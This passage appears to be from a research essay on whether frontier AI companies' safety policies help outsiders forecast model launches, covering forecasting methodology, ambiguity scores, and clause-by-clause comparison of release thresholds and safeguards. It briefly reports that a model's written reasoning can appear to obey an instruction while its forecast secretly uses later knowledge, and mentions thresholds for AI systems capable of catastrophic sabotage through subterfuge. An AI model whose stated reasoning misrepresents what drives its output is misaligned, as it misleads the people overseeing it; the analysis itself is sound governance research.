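The most obvious question, "Will the company release this model?", is poorly suited to measuring policy gain. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate *b* can expect a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*). If companies release half their models, this score is 0.25, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. If they release 98%, it is 0.0196, so even a perfect forecaster can improve on it by less than 0.02.

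Combining common and rare events in one average makes this worse. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who gets every rare event right but knows only the base rate for the other questions scores 0.125. Another who knows only the base rate for the rare events but is moderately good at the 50% questions scores about 0.10, and seems better because lower scores are better. In a study of launches, a forecaster who foresaw the one withheld model could rank below someone who was good at guessing launch dates.

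A good score also does not prove skill if most of the questions have the same answer. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) found that the language models of the time tended to guess that most events would not happen, which earns a good score on many sets of forecasting questions.

It is better to ask questions with less lopsided answers. Four suit AI launches:

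| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Date | Will the public be able to use the model by 31 March? |
| Access | At launch, will access be public, limited to vetted users, or internal only? |
| Threshold finding | Will the system card report that the model has reached the company's biology threshold? |
| Safeguard level | Will the company launch the model with the stronger safeguards that its policy attaches to that threshold? |

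The policies address the threshold finding and the safeguard level more directly than the launch date, so those two should show a larger policy gain if the text has any influence. Questions about access have more than two possible answers, so their Brier score is the sum of the squared errors for all the options. A forecaster who gives public access a probability of 0.6, vetted access 0.3 and internal use 0.1 scores 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.86 if the company chooses vetted access. These scores run from 0 to 2, so researchers should not average them with scores from yes-or-no questions.

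Conditional questions can test a single clause of the policy, such as "If the company finds that the model has reached the biology threshold, will the public get access within 60 days?" The organisers cancel the question if the company makes no such finding, so they would need many launches to get a few usable answers. They could also report separately on launches that might go either way, identified beforehand as those to which the forecasters without the policy gave a probability between 20% and 80%.

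### Three reasons a forecast can fail

Readers of a policy may forecast a launch badly because the text is too vague to show what the company will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) identifies two ways companies leave their decisions open. They use discretionary language, as when OpenAI writes that "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", and they postpone specifying safeguards until the dangerous capability appears.

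Even if the text is clear, outsiders might not know the facts it depends on. If a policy requires strong filters once a model passes a particular test, an outsider who does not know the test result can only guess whether the company will add them. The company might also depart from its policy even when the text is clear and the facts are public. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), it often remains unclear whether companies adhere to their own policies.

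Researchers can separate these causes by varying what the forecasters see. Every group has general public information and the policy. One group gets nothing else, a second also gets the model's test results, and a third also gets an organised record of the company's past decisions.

| Cause | Comparison | Sign of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Vague text | Readers who have the policy and the same facts, compared with one another | They disagree about what the policy requires |
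| Hidden facts | Policy only, compared with policy plus test results | Test results improve the forecasts |
| Departure from the text | Policy only, compared with policy plus the company's record | The record improves the forecasts by moving them away from what readers agree the policy requires |

The comparison for hidden facts probably exaggerates how much those facts matter, because test results usually appear in the system card, which is likely to contain clues to the decision, as court judgments do. Results from an outside tester who finished before the decision would be better.

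A company's record can also improve forecasts when the company has never departed from its policy. If the policy calls for "adequate" safeguards and the company has always treated a certain kind of filter as adequate, readers can learn from the record how the company interprets the word. To separate interpretation from departure, the organisers can ask each forecaster what the policy requires in this case and then what the company will do. Disagreement on the first question suggests that the text is vague. If nearly all the forecasters agree on what the policy requires but expect the company to do something else, they are forecasting a departure.

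### Measuring vagueness without waiting for launches

Nobody has to wait for a launch to find out whether readers agree about a policy. Researchers can invent cases, supply all the facts and ask readers what the policy allows. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, turn the answers into a score. For each case, a reader's judgment *x* is 1 if the policy permits the action, 0 if it prohibits it and 0.5 if the reader cannot tell. If *x̄* is the average over all readers:

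Disagreement on one case = 4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*)

A case's ambiguity score is 0 when all readers give the same definite answer and 1 when they are evenly split. The policy's ambiguity score is the average over all cases. In an invented example, ten people read a clause that allows release once a company has "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and they apply it to a model whose filters stop 95% of dangerous requests. If five readers think the policy permits release and five think it does not, the case's score is 1. If nine agree and one does not, it is 0.36.

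The score is also 1 if all ten readers say they cannot tell. Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani raised this distinction for legal texts in 2010, in a paper whose abstract appeared in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cool Forthcoming Article*. They asked whether calling a law ambiguous means that one reader is unsure of its meaning or that ordinary readers would disagree about it. Dong and colleagues' score includes both and can separate them exactly:

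4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*) = average of 4*x*(1 − *x*) + 4 × variance of *x* between readers

The first part measures how unsure individual readers are, and the variance measures how much they differ from one another. The two may need different remedies. In earlier work that Dong and colleagues describe, giving people more context reduced their individual uncertainty, while discussion reduced their disagreement.

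Language models can roughly stand in for some of the readers. Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university speech policies, from platitudes to precise legal tests, and paired them with 20 real campus controversies. Thirty people judged each policy. When language models played a range of stakeholders and judged the same cases, their ranking of the policies correlated at 0.48 with the human ranking. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was worked much less well. For a set of policies designed to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, the direct ratings nearly reversed the correct order.

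Language models can also disagree about whether a chatbot's reply complies with a rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Five language models judged whether chatbot replies complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the cases. Telling the models how to interpret the five most divisive rules, for instance narrowly or according to their purpose, usually reduced the disagreement. This suggests that an AI company could make its policy more predictable by explaining how it interprets its own terms.

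Some evidence suggests that unclear text leads to real disputes. In Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal used a language model to grade the rules of 10,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, prediction markets where people bet on future events. Given one contract that had ended in a dispute and one that had not, a second model using only those grades could identify the disputed one about three times in four. Events that are hard to judge may also be hard to write rules for, so the wording might not have caused every dispute. The grading model may also have already known about some of the disputes.

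Readers might all agree on what a clause requires and still be wrong about what the company will do, which seriously limits agreement as a measure of predictability. A high ambiguity score is a sign that forecasts from the text will be poor, but forecasts can also be poor when the score is low. The scores also depend on the chosen cases and readers, so researchers comparing companies have to use the same cases and a similar panel of readers for every policy.

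### A protocol for a full study

The organisers should first save dated copies of the policy and of everything else that forecasters may read. Searching the live web with a date filter is not a safe substitute, because a forecaster researching an old launch could pick up hints about how it ended. Search engines use what people care about today to rank old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, though it became world-famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. Publishers also sometimes update pages without changing the date.

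Next, the organisers write the questions and the rules for settling them. Hall and Paschal found that three flaws predicted disputes especially well: a vague central question, doubt about who or what counts, and no named source for the answer. For an AI launch, the rules should define "public access", cover the possibility that the company renames the model, and specify the web page that will be used to settle the question. They should also separate the company's decision from what customers can use a week later, since a government may intervene, as it did with Fable 5.

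Even a low error rate in settling questions matters when one outcome is rare. Paleka and colleagues cite an earlier project in which an automated system got 1–5% of answers wrong. If companies withhold only 2% of their models, errors at that rate could be as common as withheld models, so people should check the answers by hand.

The organisers then decide at random which forecasters receive the policy. If forecasters could choose, those who read it would probably be more interested and better informed to begin with. Someone who has read Google DeepMind's policy cannot join the group without it for the company's next launch, but can join that group for a company whose policy they have never read. Assigning people separately for each company lets the same person forecast with the policy for some companies and without it for others.

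The forecasters without the policy should get something else of similar length to read, such as the company's product announcements. Otherwise, any apparent gain from reading the policy might come from spending more time thinking about the company. News reports often paraphrase the policies, so a study that lets forecasters read the news measures what the original text adds to press coverage. Excluding news reports would let the study measure the value of the policy's content, but under conditions that few real outsiders face.

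Language models avoid the problem of unreading, because the organisers can give the same model the same question twice, with and without the policy, and neither answer affects the other. The forecasting benchmark ForecastBench already runs its basic models with and without a prediction market's price for the same event. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared 2,916 matched pairs of results from 30 runs and found that seeing the price helped in 29 of the runs. The typical improvement was about 16 points on an index where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The same comparison with a safety policy in place of the price would measure policy gain.

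However, many models will already have been trained on the policy and may retain parts of it even when they aren't given the text. In that case, the measured gain from providing the text will be too small. Policies revised after a model's training ended give a cleaner test, because the new clauses can't have been in its training data.

Knowledge of the outcome is a more serious source of contamination. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions and found that telling them to ignore everything after a certain date did not remove the advantage of knowing the outcome. It also warns that a model's written reasoning can appear to follow the instruction while its forecast still benefits from later information. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes the same risk for models that read central-bank statements. A model trained on later commentary can recall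 that inflation rose after a 2021 statement instead of inferring the rise from the statement itself.

Developers' stated training cutoffs are not a reliable safeguard either. GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month, although it may have guessed from earlier reports. A model's release date is a safer limit.

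The choice of questions can also give away answers. If a study in December 2026 includes only questions that are already settled, the answer to "Will the company release this model before 2030?" must be yes, because a no would not be known until 2030. Organisers can avoid this by including only questions whose deadline has passed, or by asking about the future. *ForecastBench* (2024) uses only questions that are still open when forecasters submit their answers. A study of safety policies should do the same for its main result and use past launches only for practice.

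Finally, the organisers should publish their analysis plan before the first launch, including the main score, the baseline and the planned number of launches. Several questions about one launch should count as one observation, because a single surprise can affect them all. One event, such as a new law, may also delay launches by different companies. A forecaster who bets heavily on such an event could rank first by luck, so the study should cover launches from several periods and avoid giving prizes only to the winner.

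### How good language models are at forecasting

A study like this would have been less useful two years ago, when language models were clearly worse than the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

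The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems had kept improving while the human baseline stayed fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. A contest with new human forecasts gives similar results, though. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been about 20 points. Four of the professionals in the 2026 contest still beat every individual AI system.

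*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026, AI forecasters held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and AI systems. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters, and had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

The leading AI forecasting systems search for news, break the question into parts and combine several forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of contests run by Metaculus, reports that 86% of the winning entrants in autumn 2025 averaged multiple forecasts. About a third of the winners, but none of the losing entrants, looked up similar questions that had already been settled. For AI launches, this would mean looking at how companies handled comparable models.

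Good results on these benchmarks may not carry over to questions about launches, because many benchmark questions come with a market price and most questions about a company's safeguards will not. Dominus found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they had been shown, and that none clearly beat it once he allowed for the number of comparisons. Without the price, ForecastBench's basic models scored 51.5 on the index, hardly better than always answering 50%. Those models also had no access to news, so a well-equipped system should do better.

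Conditional questions are another weak point. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to believed that the systems still trailed the best human forecasters, and the institute is preparing a new test. Both people and machines have also made poor forecasts about AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it then did. This matters for predicting launches because a forecaster who underestimates a new model's abilities will also underestimate the chance that it crosses a threshold, even if they understand the policy well.

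## What the policies say about release, clause by clause

How much a safety policy helps a forecaster depends on the wording of its release clauses. A release clause usually specifies a trigger, often a capability threshold, and what the company must do once a model reaches it. The clause may also name the person who decides whether the company's response is good enough, and list exceptions. Companies settle some of these parts in advance and leave others open until they have a model to judge.

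### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a provision a rule if it fixes the answer before a case arises, and a standard if it leaves the answer to later judgment. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed the choice between them in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A law might forbid driving faster than 55 miles an hour, or forbid driving at an excessive speed. The legislature decides how fast is too fast when it writes the first law, but the second leaves that decision to a court after the police have stopped someone.

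Kaplow argued that a rule takes more work to write than a standard, because the legislature has to find answers for cases that may never come up. Under a standard, though, drivers have to guess how a court would see their conduct, and the court has to work out an answer each time. The extra work of writing a rule therefore tends to be worthwhile where the same situation keeps recurring, as with speeding. By this reasoning, AI companies have some excuse for writing standards, because each launches only a few major models a year, and each model can do things its predecessor could not.

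A forecaster who knows a car's speed can tell whether the driver broke a 55-mile-per-hour limit. If the law instead requires a "reasonable" speed, the forecaster also has to predict how a judge will apply that standard. Safety policies add a complication, because the company that writes the standard also applies it to its own model.

A simplified launch shows how this affects a forecast. Let *t* be the chance that the company finds its model has reached a threshold, and *s* the chance that it then judges its safeguards good enough by the planned date. If nothing else can delay the launch:

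P(launch on schedule) = (1 − *t*) + *t* × *s*

With *t* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.7, the probability of release is 0.88. If the threshold were a test score that outsiders could check, *t* would become either 0, which raises the forecast to 1, or 1, which lowers it to 0.7. A precise threshold can therefore leave a forecaster less sure if the policy is vague about the safeguards required once it is crossed. The 0.7 would move towards 0 or 1 only if the policy also had a precise rule for the safeguards.

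### Triggers

METR credited eight policies with both capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Four of these five companies rewrote theirs in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. The newest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on the company's *Frontier safety* page is 3.1, from 17 April. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* reached version 2 on 7 April, and xAI (2026) issued its current text on 30 June.

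The exception is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is still at version 2, from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit new laws, but wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". OpenAI was still using the framework in August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a coming model, Astra.

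Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only a few hundred. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to make catastrophic sabotage plausible. None of the four covers cyberattacks, although Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability.

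The fourth threshold, for automated research, is the most exact. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means that two years of normal progress happen in one. For example, if effective computing power (a measure that combines hardware with better algorithms) normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. The definition still left a doubtful case, in which overall progress is steady but would be far slower without AI tools. In July, Anthropic decided that this would not count, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

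OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It is Critical if it can, without human help, develop working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a broad goal. Some self-improvement thresholds are numerical. For example, one sign of a Critical model is that OpenAI achieves a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

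These numbers are of limited use to outsiders, because only OpenAI can see how fast its research is going. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but the framework does not give the values. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews each launch, also makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence.

Google DeepMind's definitions are looser still. A model reaches the company's cyber threshold if it gives attackers enough help to cause additional "expected harm at severe scale". The company does not say how much harm counts as severe, or how likely it has to be. It also sets alert thresholds to detect when a model may soon reach one of the main thresholds, but it does not publish figures for those either.

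Meta publishes actual test scores. In cybersecurity, it starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in every category, Meta rates its risk "moderate or lower". If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and will not deploy it in the planned way until harder tests are complete. Ten attempts make this a sensitive alarm. If the attempts are independent and a model solves every puzzle with probability *p* on each attempt, the share it solves within ten is

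1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

which reaches 75% when *p* is only about 13%.

Meta's harder tests are only examples of what would confirm the high rating, so a model could earn it in other ways. The examples include breaking into a realistic corporate network without setting off an alert and producing working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

xAI (2025) described its December 2025 framework as outlining "quantitative thresholds". The June 2026 text still refers to "risk tiers" and to deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, but xAI doesn't define the tiers or give any thresholds.

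### What the company must then do

For non-novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which screen requests and answers, along with access controls, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security for the model's weights. Anthropic may change the details as long as the protections as a whole don't get weaker. This minimum is more useful to a forecaster than almost anything else in the five texts, because it refers to safeguards that already exist.

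Anthropic's other responses are weaker. Its policy has one column for the company's own plans and another for its recommendations to the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two columns can differ widely. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that companies make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal the model or reliably get round its safeguards. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers. For misaligned systems, it plans to describe the risk and its monitoring in published reports. For automated research, it lists ambitious security projects, logging of all critical development work, checks on the model's behaviour, and outside review of the reports.

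None of these company plans requires Anthropic to hold back a model if the protections fall short. Its first policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The only promise to delay is now in an appendix about competitors. Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendations on non-novel weapons and misaligned systems but does not guarantee that it will.

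OpenAI will not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To show this, the company can argue, for example, that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring would catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The first two arguments could support a public launch and the third a restricted one, so a forecaster can't tell from this clause which to expect. The Safety Advisory Group is supposed to try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is a small clue that narrower access or an extra filter is more likely than a long delay.

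The framework's requirements also differ by area. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it externally, and safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. For a model rated High in self-improvement, the table of specific requirements lists only security controls.

OpenAI's appendix of possible safeguards is long, but the company describes it as illustrative, not a definitive checklist. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A company that has to be 99% confident in its filters may make a different decision from one that has to be 80% confident, and the framework's phrase "sufficiently minimize" could describe either standard.

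At the Critical level, the instruction is much plainer. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. However, OpenAI can end the halt by writing the missing standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Once the standard exists, the decision again depends on whether the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, now during development as well as at release.

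Google DeepMind's policy clearly permits release in one case, when a model reaches none of the policy's thresholds, because the company will then treat the severe risks as acceptable. If a model reaches a misuse threshold, the company must reduce the remaining risk to "an acceptable level" before releasing it externally. At the more serious thresholds, it must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

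Google DeepMind's framework recommends a level of security for the weights at each of the more serious thresholds. But the company can also proceed if it judges that a different level is adequate, for example because it matches the security of similar models elsewhere, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. So an outsider who knew that the company had missed the recommended level could not conclude that it would delay.

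Meta permits deployment of a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce the risk to that of a "moderate or lower" model. The previous version of its policy had "Do not release" in the corresponding place. Meta again gives sample scores, which it calls illustrative and may revise. On BioTIER, a test of how models respond to dangerous biology questions, at least 80% of answers must be refusals or otherwise safe. The minimum falls to 40% when testers use a typical set of attacks. Meta may demand more, and says it will also work towards consistent refusal against the best known attacks. For models with certain advanced abilities, it wants at least 40% on an honesty test called MASK and at most 50% on Agent Misalignment, a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents.

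Under xAI's policy, the company will proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. To reach that determination, it may limit the full model to trusted partners and government agencies, restrict features for some users, or repeat the assessment.

### Who decides

Under a standard, it matters a good deal who decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so a forecaster trying to interpret a vague phrase should look at how the officer has used it.

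OpenAI gives the final decision to its chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decide without it, since the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision, so an outsider has to consider the board as well. Meta's text is slightly inconsistent. One passage lets either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approve a model, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

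Google DeepMind identifies its decision-maker for releases only as "the appropriate governance function", and xAI doesn't name one. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found the section on governance thin and the framework still reliant on internal judgment. A forecaster using these two policies would not know whose past decisions to look up.

### What rivals' models change

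Anthropic makes its only firm promises to delay in its appendix on competitors, and they apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold. First, if Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

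In a third situation, which falls between these two and may be more likely than either, one rival has a comparable model and poor safeguards, or nobody outside knows how good its safeguards are. Neither promise applies then. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, so a forecaster knows that a pause is possible but not when to expect one. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, though it would not necessarily delay anything to do so.

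Competitors also affect Anthropic's ordinary decisions. A company makes a marginal risk argument when it claims that its model adds little danger because others already pose the same risk. If this argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These duties apply only if Anthropic first decides that the industry-wide risk is high.

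OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI has acknowledged the change, but they would struggle to check its judgment about overall risk.

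Under its framework, Google DeepMind can consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them when it judges the remaining risk of misuse. It doesn't need a special procedure to do this. If a similar model is already available with few safeguards, the framework treats the added risk of a Google release as probably low. The company doesn't have to announce that a rival's model affected its decision. It can also skip the usual capability assessment for small releases to trusted testers if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

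Neither Meta nor xAI has a separate clause that relaxes its safeguards because of a competitor. Meta compares new models with similar ones elsewhere when it assesses their risks, and xAI's test of acceptability is broad enough that the company doesn't need such a clause.

Because of these clauses, a forecaster often has to predict what more than one company will do. A model that would need strong safeguards in March might need weaker ones in June if a rival has released a similar model in between.

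The table classifies the main parts of the clauses. Where a part mixes the two forms, it gives both.

| Company and clause | Trigger | Required response | Decision-maker | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic training (standard) | Protections at least as strong as today's (mostly rule) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (rule) | Board and trust must approve if marginal risk plays "a major role" (standard, then rule) |
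| Anthropic, automated research | Replacement of research staff, or doubled progress (rule and standard) | Security, monitoring and review projects (rule and standard) | Same as above (rule) | Delay promised only in two competitor scenarios (standard) |
| OpenAI, High | Described abilities, judged as a whole (standard) | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk before release (standard) | Chief executive or delegate (rule) | Weaker safeguards possible after a rival's release, on three conditions (rule and standard) |
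| OpenAI, Critical | Described abilities, with some figures (mostly standard) | Halt development until a standard exists (rule), then meet it (standard) | Same as above (rule) | Same as above (rule and standard) |
| Google DeepMind, misuse | Help that leads to severe expected harm (standard) | Safety case at serious thresholds (rule) and "acceptable" risk (standard) | Unnamed "governance function" (open) | Rivals' models count in the ordinary assessment (standard) |
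| Meta, high risk | Puzzle scores (rule), then realistic tests (standard) | Reduce risk to "moderate or lower" (standard, with sample scores) | Chief AI Officer or risk director (mostly rule) | No competitor clause |
| xAI, all frontier models | Any wider release (rule) | "Acceptable" risk (standard) | Not named (open) | No competitor clause |

Most of the firm rules specify who signs off, what evidence the company must prepare and which protections it must keep. Whether the company releases a dangerous model usually depends on a standard rather than a firm rule.

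### How the policies scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* provides the most detailed evidence that this wording hinders prediction. It is a study of twelve policies by SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. SaferAI's researchers based their 65 criteria on practice in established high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their ideal policy pairs measurable levels of risk with measurable levels of safeguards. If risk reaches one level, the safeguards have to reach the matching level, and if they can't, the company pauses. In Kaplow's terms, both the trigger and the response would be rules.

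Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve policies on every criterion would score 54%, which is three times the median but still well short of the ideal.

| Area | Median score | Best practice of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
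| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

Analysis and evaluation had the lowest combined score of any area. It matters a good deal to forecasters because it covers how much risk a company will accept. Every company scored below 25% on defining that level of risk. Several used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and often didn't make clear who had the final say or a veto.

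SaferAI concluded that vague commitments "make it difficult to predict company decisions", and that the policies may be more useful for a company's own planning than for outsiders trying to hold it to account. The wording of the clauses supports this, but the study did not test it. Nobody in the study forecast a launch, with or without a policy, so it doesn't show how much reading a policy improves forecasts.

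Some of the criteria also do little to help forecasters predict when the next model will come out. For example, a company can raise its score by involving internal auditors, which may be good practice but has little bearing on release dates. SaferAI acknowledges that companies' practices may not match their written commitments, that it assessed whether commitments exist, not how good they are, and that scoring involves subjective judgment.

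The study dates from December 2025, and of the five companies compared here, only OpenAI has kept the same policy since. Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2 in the list that METR published at about that time. The company has since separated its own plans from its industry recommendations, so its 34% doesn't describe the current text. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also replaced their policies.

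### One model under five policies

Suppose all five companies have trained the same model. In tests, it finds an unknown flaw in widely used software and, without human help, writes working code that criminals could use to cause huge financial losses. It helps with biology about as much as each company's previous model and does little to speed up AI research. An outsider has these results and the five policies but knows nothing about the companies' past actions.

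Under Meta's policy, the outsider could forecast with some confidence that the model would be rated high risk, because working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software is one of Meta's own examples of high risk. The model would probably refuse dangerous hacking requests from ordinary users, while software companies and other defenders might get fuller access. Meta would be much less likely to publish the weights than to release the model in an app, because it has to consider attackers who could retrain a downloaded model. The outsider could not tell how long Meta would need to reduce the risk to "moderate or lower", or whether it would settle for the sample scores.

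OpenAI would very likely classify the model as High in cybersecurity. These results alone would not meet the definition of Critical. That requires either working exploits for many well-defended systems, or new kinds of attack on well-defended targets that the model devises and carries out from only a broad goal. The outsider could expect safeguards against misuse before release and a public account of them afterwards. But the text gives little basis for predicting whether OpenAI would offer the model to everyone with filters or only to vetted security firms. If later tests showed that the model met either Critical criterion, the forecast should shift sharply towards a halt in development. The length of the halt would depend on how quickly OpenAI could write the missing standard.

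The test results would be less useful for forecasting Google DeepMind, because the outsider would still have to guess whether the company considered the expected harm severe enough to require a safety case. The framework does not commit the company to publishing that safety case. The best additional evidence would come from other companies. If a rival had already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a forecaster should give a Google release a higher probability.

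Anthropic's policy would suggest an ordinary public release, because it has no cyber threshold that would prevent one. An outsider could be fairly sure that the existing biology filters would stay in place and that the company would publish its regular risk report within six months of the last one. But the outsider couldn't tell from either fact whether Anthropic would restrict the model because of its hacking skills. Anthropic did restrict Mythos for that reason, so it would have been wrong to treat the missing threshold as a promise to release.

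With only xAI's policy, the outsider could expect filters, monitoring, and a model trained to refuse to help with attacks, since xAI lists all three among its cyber safeguards. The release clause would add almost nothing, because xAI would have determined that the risks were acceptable whether it launched the model to the public, launched it only to a few trusted partners, or launched it six months late.

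## Deciding whether a danger threshold has been crossed

The outsider in the last example knew what the model could do. Real forecasters rarely know this, so they have to estimate *t*, the chance that the company will find that a threshold has been crossed. That requires predicting the company's judgment as well as the model's scores.

### From test results to a finding

Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. It bases its finding on the version it intends to release and on the trend across earlier snapshots. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because a refusal could hide what the model can do. Anthropic may skip the more laborious trials for a model that doesn't advance the frontier.

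Under version 2.2 of its policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic required staff to argue in writing, from the test results, that the model was far enough below each threshold. They had to identify the most likely routes to harm, show that testers had tried as hard as a realistic attacker would, and informally forecast how much the model's results might improve before the next round of tests. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the argument was good enough.

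The September 2026 biology results for Mythos 5.1 leave plenty of room for judgment:

| Test | Result | Anthropic's mark for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a pathogen (two tasks) | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA fragments that evade screening | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10, by at least one method |

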